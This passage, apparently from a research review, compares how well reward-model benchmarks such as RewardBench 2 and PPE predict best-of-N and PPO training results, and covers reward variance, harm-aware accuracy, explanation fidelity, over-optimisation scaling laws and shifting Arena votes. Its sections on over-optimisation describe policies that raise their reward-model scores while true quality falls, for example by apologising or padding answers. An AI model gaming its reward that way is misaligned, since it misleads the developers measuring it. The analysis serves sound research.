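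The average test score correlated at 0.87 with the reward model's score on *RewardBench 2*. The Factuality domain was the best single predictor. The Math domain predicted the mathematics and coding tests especially well, so the separate domain scores can help a developer with one use in mind. The Focus and Ties domains predicted less, probably because none of the seven tests required what they measure.

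A strong correlation is to be expected here because best-of-N is almost the same task as the benchmark. In both, the reward model has to find the best answer in a fixed set that it can't influence. The result also depends on which model writes the answers. The team had tried stronger chat models, but so many of their 16 answers were correct that choosing among them made little difference.

*ToolRM* (2025) reports similar results for tasks that require a language model to call software tools. Across 11 reward models, with 32 answers per prompt, scores on the paper's own benchmark had an average correlation of 0.84 with task accuracy. The correlation ranged from 0.62 to 0.94, depending on which model wrote the answers.

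### The same comparison after PPO

In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT by PPO with 17 reward models and averaged each resulting model's scores on nine tests. Before PPO, the model averaged 54.1. A version that Ai2 had trained by DPO on the same preference data as many of the reward models averaged 60.3.

Nine of the reward models came from the same family as the policy, and their training data covered the prompts used in PPO. Their *RewardBench 2* scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.5, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model that produced the best policy had the second-lowest benchmark score of the nine, 55.5. Three more reward models from the same family were trained on deliberately reversed labels and scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1. Policies trained with these scored 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0, respectively. The benchmark identified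 reward models bad enough to waste a training run or ruin the policy, but above a moderate score it did not predict which reward models would produce better policies.

For each run, the team reported the best checkpoint (a copy of the policy saved partway through training) across a range of settings. This is reasonable if developers would do the same, but it could hide differences between reward models in how quickly a policy gets worse when trained for too long.

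The remaining five reward models had some of the highest benchmark scores but gave some of the worst results. Three started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. The other two started from Tulu but were trained only on a preference dataset assembled by Skywork, whose prompts differ from those in the PPO runs. The table compares five reward models trained with the same learning rate for one pass through the data.

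| Starting point of the reward model | Preference data | *RewardBench 2* | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 60.0 | 53.6 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 65.8 | 49.2 | 58.5 |

The reward models in the first two rows differ only in their starting model. The Llama-based one scored higher on the benchmark and picked better answers from a set of 16, but the policy trained with it scored almost six points lower and hardly improved on the untrained model. The next two rows show a smaller reversal of the same kind. Training on the wrong prompts lowered the score less, by between one and two points in this comparison and by about three for the other reward model of that kind.

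The two starting points, Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, were both built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and differ only in the further training that Ai2 and Meta gave it. Malik and colleagues repeated the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty for moving away from the starting policy and found the same gap, but did not establish its cause. In a separate test on 977 prompts, they found that reward models rank answers from their own model family slightly higher than other reward models do. This shows that lineage affects scores, but it doesn't explain why training fails.

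The finding about lineage is based on only three reward models and one policy, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere. PPE offers a partial counterexample, since the InternLM2-7B reward model is not from the Llama family but still produced one of the better-liked chat models. However, that experiment used DPO on a fixed set of answers, where lineage may matter less. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers who use PPO take the data and settings used to train a high-scoring reward model and apply them to a model from the policy's own family.

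None of these outcomes involved a human vote. A policy that scores 60 on nine tests is probably better at mathematics and following instructions than one that scores 54, but the experiment can't show which policy people would rather talk to.

### Benchmarks agree with one another more than with training results

Using another benchmark would probably not have helped a developer pick the right reward models, because the benchmarks score models similarly. Malik and colleagues ran their 17 reward models on the original RewardBench, both halves of PPE, and RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can spot subtle errors despite differences in style. Correlations among the five sets of scores, including those from *RewardBench 2*, ranged from 0.89 to 0.98.

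Part of this agreement comes from the three reward models with reversed labels, which did badly on everything. Without them, the correlation between *RewardBench 2* and accuracy on PPE's human votes drops from 0.89 to 0.46. Removing them changes the correlation with PPO results even more. Calculated from the published scores, it goes from 0.72 across all 17 reward models to −0.72 across the remaining 14. The correlation with best-of-16 results falls only from 0.91 to 0.65, so among those 14 models the benchmark was still a useful guide to how well a reward model picks answers, though it was misleading about how well one works for training.

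The correlation reversed to −0.72 because the reward models with the wrong lineage or prompts happened to have high benchmark scores, not because accuracy harms training. Among the nine reward models that matched the policy, the correlation is −0.26, which means very little because their results are so close together.

For the same 14 reward models, all four other benchmarks correlated negatively with the results of PPO, from −0.29 for accuracy on PPE's human votes to −0.81 for the original RewardBench. Accuracy on human votes had predicted Arena ratings very well in PPE's own experiment, but it did not predict test scores in this one. The two experiments differ in policy, training method and outcome measured, and any of these differences could explain the conflicting results.

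*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) also found a negative correlation between accuracy on *RewardBench 2* and how much a policy improved in training. Accuracy predicted improvement better when the test pairs came from the data used to train the policy.

### Experiments in which the true reward is known

Researchers can't use human votes or test scores to measure exactly how far a reward model departs from what they want. To get around this, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as the true measure of quality and the other nine as imperfect substitutes, which gave 90 pairs.

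For every combination, the team calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved. For example, if training directly on the true reward raises a policy's true score from 2 to 6, and training on a substitute raises it from 2 to 5, the substitute achieves three quarters of the possible improvement. Accuracy on RewardBench's prompts, with labels from the true reward, correlated with this measure at 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Substitutes with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies.

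These correlations are probably higher than a developer would see in practice. The ten reward models all started from the same language model, which was also the policy, and they differed only in how many of their labels were wrong. There could be no mismatches of lineage or prompts, which did the most damage in the *RewardBench 2* experiment. The 90 combinations also reuse the same ten reward models, so they are not independent observations.

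In their controlled setting, Wen and colleagues tested whether a benchmark improves when its test answers come from the policy itself, since those are the answers the reward model will have to score. They found no consistent benefit. The rank correlation rose slightly for PPO, from 0.61 to 0.65, but fell for best-of-N, from 0.75 to 0.64. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the rank correlation for PPO from 0.64 to 0.67, a change within the margin of error. This gives modest support at best to the use of four answers per prompt in *RewardBench 2*.

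Testing reward models on the same subject they would be used for improved prediction only with best-of-N. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the outcome on mathematics prompts under best-of-N, but 0.15 after PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO, because every update changes the whole policy. If so, a high score in one domain of a benchmark is weaker evidence of how well a reward model will work for training than for picking answers.

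### Later tests with other benchmarks and policies

Several later experiments found that accuracy on general benchmarks predicts training results poorly. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tested 17 reward models with the same starting policy that Malik and colleagues used. It trained the policy with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual version of RewardBench, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results (a correlation below 0.32), while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60% (a correlation above 0.77). For reward models that give written reasons for their verdicts, *R-Align* (2026) found correlations of only 0.22 to 0.38 between accuracy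 on three benchmarks and results after training.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) comes closer to testing what people like, because it measured results with style control on Arena-Hard, whose prompts come from Arena users. Larger reward models gave better results, but those with higher RewardBench scores did not reliably do so. A reward model with 7 billion parameters raised the policy's score mainly by making its answers longer, while one with 72 billion kept their length stable. In PPE, by contrast, the largest reward model came last, but the reward models there came from many developers and differed in many ways besides size.

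*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benchmark scores still predict better chat models when a good answer depends on the individual user. It contains 2,830 pairs of answers to questions posted by real users, along with a list of what each user wanted to know. The chosen answer in each pair covers what the user wanted to know, and the rejected one avoids it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer more than 4 out of 5 for factuality, relevance and helpfulness, but gave the rejected answers about 1.5 for meeting the user's wishes. The reward models did not see the user's history or wishes, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on at most 76% of the pairs in any subject area.

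Ma and colleagues then used six of the reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a very small language model, and to train the same model with PPO. Another language model, given each user's list, graded the results. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these grades was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two older benchmarks of personal preferences had lower correlations, between 0.03 and 0.14.

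Ma and colleagues conclude that their benchmark faithfully predicts how a reward model will steer a policy. Six reward models are too few to support this. If the two rankings were unrelated, chance would produce a correlation of at least 0.26 about one time in three, and at least 0.37 about one time in four. They describe their rankings as statistically robust because they tested each reward model on hundreds of questions per subject area. That makes each accuracy figure precise, but the correlation is still calculated from six data points.

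The individual results also give developers reason to be careful, because a more accurate reward model did not always do better. The most accurate of the six, InternLM2-7B, came first in both tests, but the least accurate, InternLM2-1.8B, came second in both. InternLM2-20B came last in both, so it lost to the smaller 7B version, as it had with Arena's voters. All six reward models improved the answers through best-of-16, but after PPO, two of the six policies had a lower average score than the starting policy. The team had switched off the penalty for moving away from that policy, which probably made such failures more likely.

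The table below gives the correlation between benchmark accuracy and outcome in each study that reports enough data to compare. The figures for Ma and colleagues are rank correlations, and the rest are ordinary (Pearson) correlations. The correlations for the PPO runs by Malik and colleagues come from their published scores.

| Study | Measure of the outcome | Reward models | Method | Correlation |
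|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frick and colleagues | Votes on Arena | 9 | DPO | 0.77 for accuracy on votes; negative for RewardBench |
| Malik and colleagues | Seven tests | 113 | Best-of-16 | 0.87 |
| Malik and colleagues | Nine tests | 17 | PPO | 0.72; −0.72 without the three trained on reversed labels |
| Wen and colleagues | Another reward model | 10 | Best-of-N | 0.75 |
| Wen and colleagues | Another reward model | 10 | PPO | 0.64 |
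| *ToolRM* | Tool-calling tests | 11 | Best-of-32 | 0.84 on average |
| *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* | Performance of the trained policy | 17 | GRPO | Above 0.77 for its own benchmark; below 0.32 for M-RewardBench |
| Ma and colleagues | Language-model judge with each user's wishes | 6 | Best-of-16 | 0.26 |
| Ma and colleagues | Language-model judge with each user's wishes | 6 | PPO | 0.37 |

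## Why an accurate reward model can be a poor trainer

Picking the best of N answers uses only the order of a reward model's scores. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is therefore always the best choice for this purpose. But the result of training a policy also depends on how far apart the scores are, which answers the policy tends to write, and how long the training lasts. Accuracy measures none of these, so a reward model can rank answers well and still train a policy badly.

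### When a policy's answers all get similar scores

In PPO, GRPO and similar methods, an answer becomes more or less likely depending on how its score compares with the policy's average score. In the simplest mathematical model of a policy, every possible answer has its own adjustable number, and a higher number makes the answer more likely. Each update changes that number by

learning rate × probability of the answer × (score − average score)

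If all the likely answers get nearly the same score, the term in brackets is close to zero and the policy barely changes.

Suppose a policy writes three answers equally often, and their true quality is 1, 0 and −1. Reward model P scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, which is the correct order. Reward model Q scores them 1, 0 and 0.2, so it gets one of the three pairs wrong. After one update with a learning rate of 1, the policy's average quality rises from 0 to 0.094 with Q, but only to 0.002 with P.

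Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to answers sampled from a particular policy for a particular prompt. In the example, it is 0.19 for Q and 0.00007 for P. They prove that the time needed to raise average quality by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long.

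High accuracy does not prevent this. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that trains it arbitrarily slowly, and another that gets almost every pair wrong but trains it quickly. For example, a reward model might give the best of 100 possible answers a very high score but rank the other 99 backwards. It would get only 99 of the 4,950 pairs right, or 2%, yet the policy would soon learn to write the best answer. The proof uses the simple model of a policy described above and assumes exact updates, whereas real training estimates each update from a sample of answers.

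Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them, so multiplying P's scores by 50 would not change the comparison. Even on a common scale, a reward model can have low variance for a policy if most of its score range separates other kinds of text. For example, it might score fluent text far above garbled text, which doesn't help train a policy that always writes fluently.

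To test the theory, they trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and used a published reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for true quality. They fitted five reward models to ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of training prompts that came with on-policy answers. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order.

| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
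|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with on-policy answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

True quality rose much more slowly with the squeezed reward model than with less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on an imperfect reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. After one pass, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was the highest, at 0.94.

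These correlations cover only six reward models. One of the six is artificial, with perfect accuracy and the lowest variance, and it probably accounts for much of the negative relationship with accuracy. The result also concerns how quickly training produces gains. In longer training runs, the gains from imperfect reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, so a developer with a large enough budget might still prefer the accurate reward model, although developers commonly make only a few passes over the training data.

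Of the five fitted reward models, the one fitted without on-policy answers was the most accurate on other models' answers and the least accurate on the policy's own. A benchmark built from other models' answers would have ranked it first, but Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly. Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's own answers, perhaps because none of their reward models was particularly weak on those answers.

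Reward variance also depends on the policy. Suppose a prompt has two excellent answers, and two reward models each give a high score to only one, but not the same one. A policy that almost never writes the answer its reward model scores highly gets nearly equal scores for everything it writes, so it learns very slowly. The same policy could learn fast with the other reward model. Razin and colleagues prove that, for this reason, two policies of equal starting quality can need different reward models.

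They checked this with four public reward models, whose scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9, and several policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. The reward model that gave the largest gain in true quality varied from policy to policy. The one with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own scores, but it was too inaccurate for true quality to rise to match. High reward variance therefore helps only if the reward model is also roughly accurate. Low reward variance might help explain why Malik and colleagues got poor results from accurate reward models of a different lineage from the policy, but nobody has measured it in those runs.

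The spread of scores makes no difference when developers use a reward model only to choose training pairs. Frick and colleagues used reward models this way in their experiment, which may be one reason accuracy on votes predicted its results fairly well.

### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

Ordinary accuracy counts every wrongly ordered pair equally. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, which shares most of its authors with the reward-variance paper, shows that the effect of an error depends on how the answer compares with the policy's other answers.

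An error in scoring an answer is benign if the score is still below the policy's average at the start of training. The update makes such an answer less likely whether its score is slightly or far too low. The exception is the best possible answer, which training should have made more likely. An error is also benign if the policy hardly ever writes the answer, because each update is multiplied by the answer's probability. The proof of this second claim covers only a limited stretch of training, and the answer's initial probability must be exponentially smaller the longer that stretch is.

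Errors in the reward model can help when a middling answer is better than the policy's average and more likely than the best answer. Suppose the best answer has a true quality of 1 and a probability of 1%, a middling answer has a quality of 0.8 and a probability of 30%, and the remaining 69% is spread evenly over 69 poor answers with a quality of −1. The policy's average quality is then −0.44. With correct scores, the update is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372 for the middling answer and 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014 for the best one. The middling answer gains so much faster that the best answer at first becomes rarer. Once the policy produces the middling answer almost every time, its average is close to 0.8, the best answer is only 0.2 better, and progress nearly stops.

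If the reward model wrongly scores the middling answer at −1, the average falls to −0.98 and only the best answer scores above it. The policy then moves straight towards the best answer. The paper proves that this error can save an arbitrarily long time if the best answer is rare enough at the start.

The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad answer above the best one, since the policy will eventually learn to produce the bad answer. A less obvious error is giving a bad answer a middling score. If that score is above the policy's average and the policy is more likely to produce the bad answer than the best one, it can also get stuck on the bad answer, even though the reward model ranks the best answer first.

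These results assume a single prompt and a greatly simplified policy. They also depend on how similar the answers are, because the middling answer may not be an obstacle if learning to write it also makes the best one more likely.

An experiment with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, gives the idea some support. Each training prompt had two added constraints, such as starting the answer with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each constraint met, and the other gave a full point only for meeting both. When one constraint was much easier for the model at the start, the half points could lead it to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could teach both. In some exceptions, partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed, so the starting probabilities of meeting each constraint do not alone determine which reward works better.

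### Harm-aware accuracy

The same paper turns part of this theory into a new way of scoring reward models. Ordinary accuracy requires the preferred answer to score above every rejected one. Harm-aware accuracy counts an item as correct if

highest score among the rejected answers < the larger of (score of the preferred answer, policy's average score)

The policy's average is the mean score that the same reward model gives to a sample of the policy's answers to the prompt. Suppose the preferred answer scores 0.2, the rejected answer scores 0.4, and the policy's average is 0.6. Ordinary accuracy counts this as an error because the rejected answer scores higher than the preferred one. Harm-aware accuracy does not, because both answers score below the policy's average, so training would make both less likely. For a weaker policy with an average of 0.3, the same scores count as an error under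 both measures.

The formula can be too lenient. If the preferred answer in this example were the best one available, pushing it down would do real damage, but harm-aware accuracy would still count the item as correct. The measure cannot distinguish the two cases because a benchmark's labels show which answer is better but not how good it is.

The team tested the measure on four language models with one to three billion parameters, training each with 13 reward models and repeating every run three times. It again used ArmoRM as the standard of true quality. Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in true quality than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually lost less of the possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. Giving less weight to answers that the policy rarely writes did not consistently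 help, which suggests that such answers were not the main reason accuracy predicted the gain poorly.

Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With 13 reward models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. Like ordinary accuracy, the new measure predicted less well on *RewardBench 2* items than on items from the policy's training data. The paper suggests that benchmarks may cover too few of the prompts and answers that matter in training. It also points out that rankings carry only coarse information about quality, which a better formula can't fix.

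### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Some reward models write out an explanation before choosing between two answers. *R-Align* studies whether those explanations reveal anything that the verdicts don't. It starts with two such models of almost equal accuracy. RRM-32B scored 74.7% on HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, and Qwen3-14B scored 74.1%. Their scores were also within a point of each other on *RewardBench 2* and PPE's human votes. *R-Align* used each model to train the same policy, Qwen3-8B, with PPO. The rewards climbed steadily in both runs, but the policy's results on other tests improved with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

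In one of the paper's examples, a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One answer is sympathetic and gives advice in a bulleted list, while the other describes the brain's fear response and tells the user to practise more. The reward model correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but its explanation is that the list makes the answer easier to scan. A benchmark counts this as a success. In training, the same preference could reward a policy for adding bullet points to unsympathetic answers.

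To measure the problem, the team had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each item. For HelpSteer3, Gemini combined the comments of human reviewers, and for the other two benchmarks it worked backwards from the correct label. Gemini then judged whether each reward model's explanation named the deciding difference between the answers. The fidelity score is the share of all items with both a correct verdict and a matching explanation:

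fidelity score = accuracy × (1 − share of correct verdicts with a mismatched explanation)

On HelpSteer3, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had a mismatched explanation, so its fidelity score was 30.6%. For Qwen3-14B, 40% of correct verdicts had a mismatched explanation, giving a fidelity score of 44.5%.

Accuracy on HelpSteer3 correlated at 0.37 with the trained policies' average test results, compared with 0.95 for the fidelity score. The contrast was similar on the other two benchmarks. However, the published figures imply that the comparison covers only seven reward models, and RRM-32B strongly affects the result. Without it, the correlations on HelpSteer3 are 0.81 for accuracy and 0.90 for the fidelity score. The gap is wider on PPE's votes, at 0.65 for accuracy and 0.92 for the fidelity score. The fidelity score is probably the better predictor, but the size of its advantage depends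 heavily on the failed training run with RRM-32B.

A separate comparison supports the same idea. The team further trained two versions of Qwen3-14B as reward models, rewarding one for correct verdicts alone and the other for correct verdicts only when the explanation also matched. Training on verdicts alone raised HelpSteer3 accuracy from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of correct verdicts with mismatched explanations also rose, from 40% to 47%. Policies trained with the verdict-only version averaged 59.4 on eight tests, while those trained with the other version averaged 61.7.

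The measure has several weaknesses. Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and graded the others, so a reward model that reasons like Gemini has an advantage. The check against human annotators covered only 53 items, though agreement was high. A preference can have more than one good reason, and a model's written explanation may not describe what determined its verdict. The measure also doesn't work for reward models that output only a number.

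Reward models that output only a score can still learn the wrong cue. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. This flaw might barely lower accuracy on a fixed benchmark, where apologies affect the ranking of few pairs, but a policy in training can keep apologising as long as the reward model rewards it.

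### Over-optimisation

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. With reward models, this is called over-optimisation, and it happens when a policy's score keeps rising but its true quality levels off or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) introduced the standard way to study it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, of three million to three billion parameters, on its preferences. They then optimised answers against the small models and used the large one to measure true quality.

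They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the starting policy's. For best-of-N it is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 1.8 for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in true quality followed two formulas:

best-of-N: d(α − βd)

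reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Roughly, α describes how quickly quality improves at first, and β describes how much the reward model's errors reduce it later.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The gain from best-of-N is then 0.90 with 16 answers, peaks at 1.00 with about 150, and drops to 0.66 with 60,000. The reward model's own score would keep rising, so a developer looking only at that score would see no reason to stop. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-N formula from data on up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

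This also helps explain the strong results for best-of-16 in the previous section. Sixteen answers are usually too few to reach the point where quality starts to fall, so the test is weak evidence of how a reward model behaves under heavier optimisation.

Larger reward models and more preference data both led to higher true quality. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than guessing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its quality peaked at almost the same divergence from the starting policy. Penalising this divergence worked much like stopping early, and gave no better quality at a given divergence. Gao and colleagues warn that this last result may depend on their training settings.

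Direct methods such as DPO have the same problem, even though they do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods well.

### Why accuracy doesn't reveal when quality will fall

If a reward model's errors were pure noise, its accuracy would be a good guide to over-optimisation. Suppose each score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. A fixed share of any rise in the score then reflects higher true quality, and accuracy determines that share. The share is half when the model is 75% accurate on random pairs, and about nine tenths when it is 90% accurate. Under these assumptions, further optimisation would never lower true quality.

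Since it does fall in experiments, the errors must have some other pattern. They may be concentrated among the highest-scoring answers. Accuracy is an average over the benchmark's pairs, and few of those pairs are likely to contain an answer like the top-scoring one out of thousands.

Wen and colleagues tested the relationship that the noise model predicts and found reward models that did not follow it. When they treated one of their ten reward models as the true standard, quality hardly fell under best-of-N, whichever of the others they optimised against. When they used a different one as the standard, quality fell with nearly all of the others, even though the accuracies were similar. Gao and colleagues, however, found weak support for the idea that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons perform equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size and amount of training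 data. Their measure of error uses the gaps between scores as well as the order, so it contains more information than accuracy.

How far a policy can safely be optimised also depends on how much preference data the reward model was trained on. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a limit on the gain in true quality. The limit is proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or, roughly, the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Once the divergence exceeds that logarithm, further optimisation can't be expected to help and may do harm. More data raises the limit only slowly. If the highest possible gain followed the formula exactly, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by about 25%.

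Aouad and colleagues tested the formula using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the true standard and smaller reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 of its preferences. They used up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The square root of the logarithm explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the highest gain. For the smallest reward model, the plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact shape of the curve is less certain than its flatness. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model rather than training policies, so the result may not carry over directly to PPO.

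Some researchers have begun to use over-optimisation to judge the benchmarks themselves. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* presents the RewardMATH benchmark, whose scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while those of the original RewardBench correlated only weakly. The paper recommends comparing each correct solution with several wrong ones that are similar in other respects, so that a reward model can't succeed by recognising a superficial difference. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, caution that the degree of over-optimisation should be a tool for designing benchmarks and not the goal. One reason to agree is that a reward model that gave every answer the same score would never cause over-optimisation, but it would never improve a policy either.

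### One benchmark score for every policy

A standard benchmark gives a reward model the same score whichever policy it will train. This is a reasonable simplification for best-of-N with a small N, where only the order of the answers matters. For training, no single ranking of reward models can be right for every developer, because two policies may need different reward models even if they start out equally good. The best choice could even change during a training run. As the policy's average score rises, some of the reward model's errors stop mattering, while others become important because the policy now writes answers that were once rare.

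Developers can measure some of what a benchmark leaves out. They can estimate both the reward variance and the average score that harm-aware accuracy requires by sampling a few answers per prompt from their own policy, which takes little compute compared with a training run. Neither quantity is reliable enough to be the only basis for choosing a reward model.

Benchmark scores are therefore most safely used to rule out clearly bad reward models. A developer can then test the rest in short training runs on the actual policy, checking its answers with something other than the reward model used in training. Short runs favour reward models that improve the policy quickly, so the developer also has to keep checking during the full run, when over-optimisation is more likely to appear.

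## Different prompts, different voters, and models tuned to the leaderboard

Even a reward model that suits the policy may do worse in use than on a benchmark, because users' questions differ from the benchmark's. A benchmark's builders decide how much each kind of prompt counts. On Arena, the mix depends on what visitors type, and it changes over time.

### How the mix of prompts can change the winner

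Suppose reward model X picks the right answer for 90% of safety prompts and 60% of open chat prompts, while reward model Y is right for 70% of each. If the two categories have equal weight, X averages 75% and Y averages 70%. If only 5% of users' prompts concern safety, X is right 61.5% of the time (0.05 × 90 + 0.95 × 60), while Y is still right 70% of the time. X scores higher than Y only when safety prompts make up more than a third of the mix.

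It is also sensible to weight prompts by the harm a mistake would do, as well as by how often they occur. If a mistake on a safety prompt does ten times as much harm as one in ordinary chat, safety prompts that make up 5% of the total should get about 34% of the weight, and X and Y are nearly tied. Arena's votes don't reflect this difference in harm, because a vote on a dangerous request counts no more than a vote on a harmless one.

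*RewardBench 2* gives safety one sixth of the total score. The human votes in PPE barely cover safety, because Frick and colleagues used an automatic filter to remove potentially harmful conversations before drawing their sample. In that sample, 32% of the votes concern hard prompts, 29% instruction following and 16% mathematics, with some prompts in more than one group.

The prompts also come in more than 121 languages. English accounts for 55% of them, Chinese and Russian for 11% each, and German for 4%. A reward model that matched Athene-RM-70B in every other language but guessed at random in Russian would lose less than two points of overall accuracy on these votes, yet it would be useless to a developer whose users mostly write in Russian.

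Developers who know what their users ask can multiply each domain's score by that domain's share of their traffic and add up the results. This corrects the weights, but the benchmark's prompts within a domain can still differ from the users' prompts. A competition problem and a shopkeeper's question about discounts both count as mathematics, and a reward model may judge answers to only one of them well.

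A more cautious rule judges a reward model by its weakest domain, which favours Y over X whatever the mix. In PPE's training experiment, a reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the trained chat model's rating slightly better than the reward model's average score did. Frick and colleagues first put the scores for six categories, such as coding and hard prompts, on a common scale, so that a category difficult for every reward model did not automatically count as a weakness.

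The same pattern appeared for nearly every measure they tried, not only accuracy. The difference was small enough to be chance, but developers can apply the rule without knowing what their users will ask.

### A mix that keeps moving

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited Arena using records of about two million battles. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They found that the share of non-English prompts rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Chinese reached 16.4% in March 2024, when Arena introduced a Chinese leaderboard, but was back down to 6.2% by January 2025. A chat model that writes good Russian could therefore have gained rating points over this period without changing.

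Arena's decisions also change the mix of prompts. In May 2026, for example, it began counting votes from ordinary chats that had been turned into battles, which have longer and harder prompts. It also retroactively added such votes from March to May and warned that scores might shift slightly. Arena discards these battles if the user skips the vote, so every vote it counts from them has a winner.

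Arena corrects for the biases in these votes, such as the one towards the answer on the left, by estimating them together with the ratings. If the left answer won 53% of battles between equally strong models, the fit would attribute about 21 rating points to position instead of to the models. This removes the average effect of each bias, but the change in the prompts still affects the ratings.

A changing mix of prompts is a particular problem when rating chat models that have left the site. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task but only 20% of the time on another. B therefore wins 83% of their battles when nine prompts in ten are of the first kind, but only 27% when nine in ten are of the second. If the site retires D before the mix changes, D's rating reflects only the old prompts, while B's reflects both old and new ones.

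Retiring model D halfway through the simulated battles changed the final order of the four models. Singh and colleagues chose the win rates, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but doesn't measure how large it is on Arena. The problem could affect many models, however, because they found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models included only 47.

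### Voters who become harder to please

Arena's voters are self-selected. Singh and colleagues describe them as leaning towards software developers, and cite an analysis of 33,000 released conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A different public might rank the models differently, and the HUMAINE study found that rankings did differ between voters of different ages. People can also manipulate the votes. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2025) calculated in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* that a model could move by five places or more if 10% of votes were careless or hostile.

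Voters' standards can also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1,260,967 anonymous Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of chat models that had not changed, either because their weights were published or because they were dated versions the developer had promised not to change. They measured how often voters clicked "both are bad" for the same pair over time.

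The share averaged 17.1% over the whole period and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both 2023 and 2024 for a direct comparison. The share rose in all fourteen, from an average of 15.5% to 23.3%.

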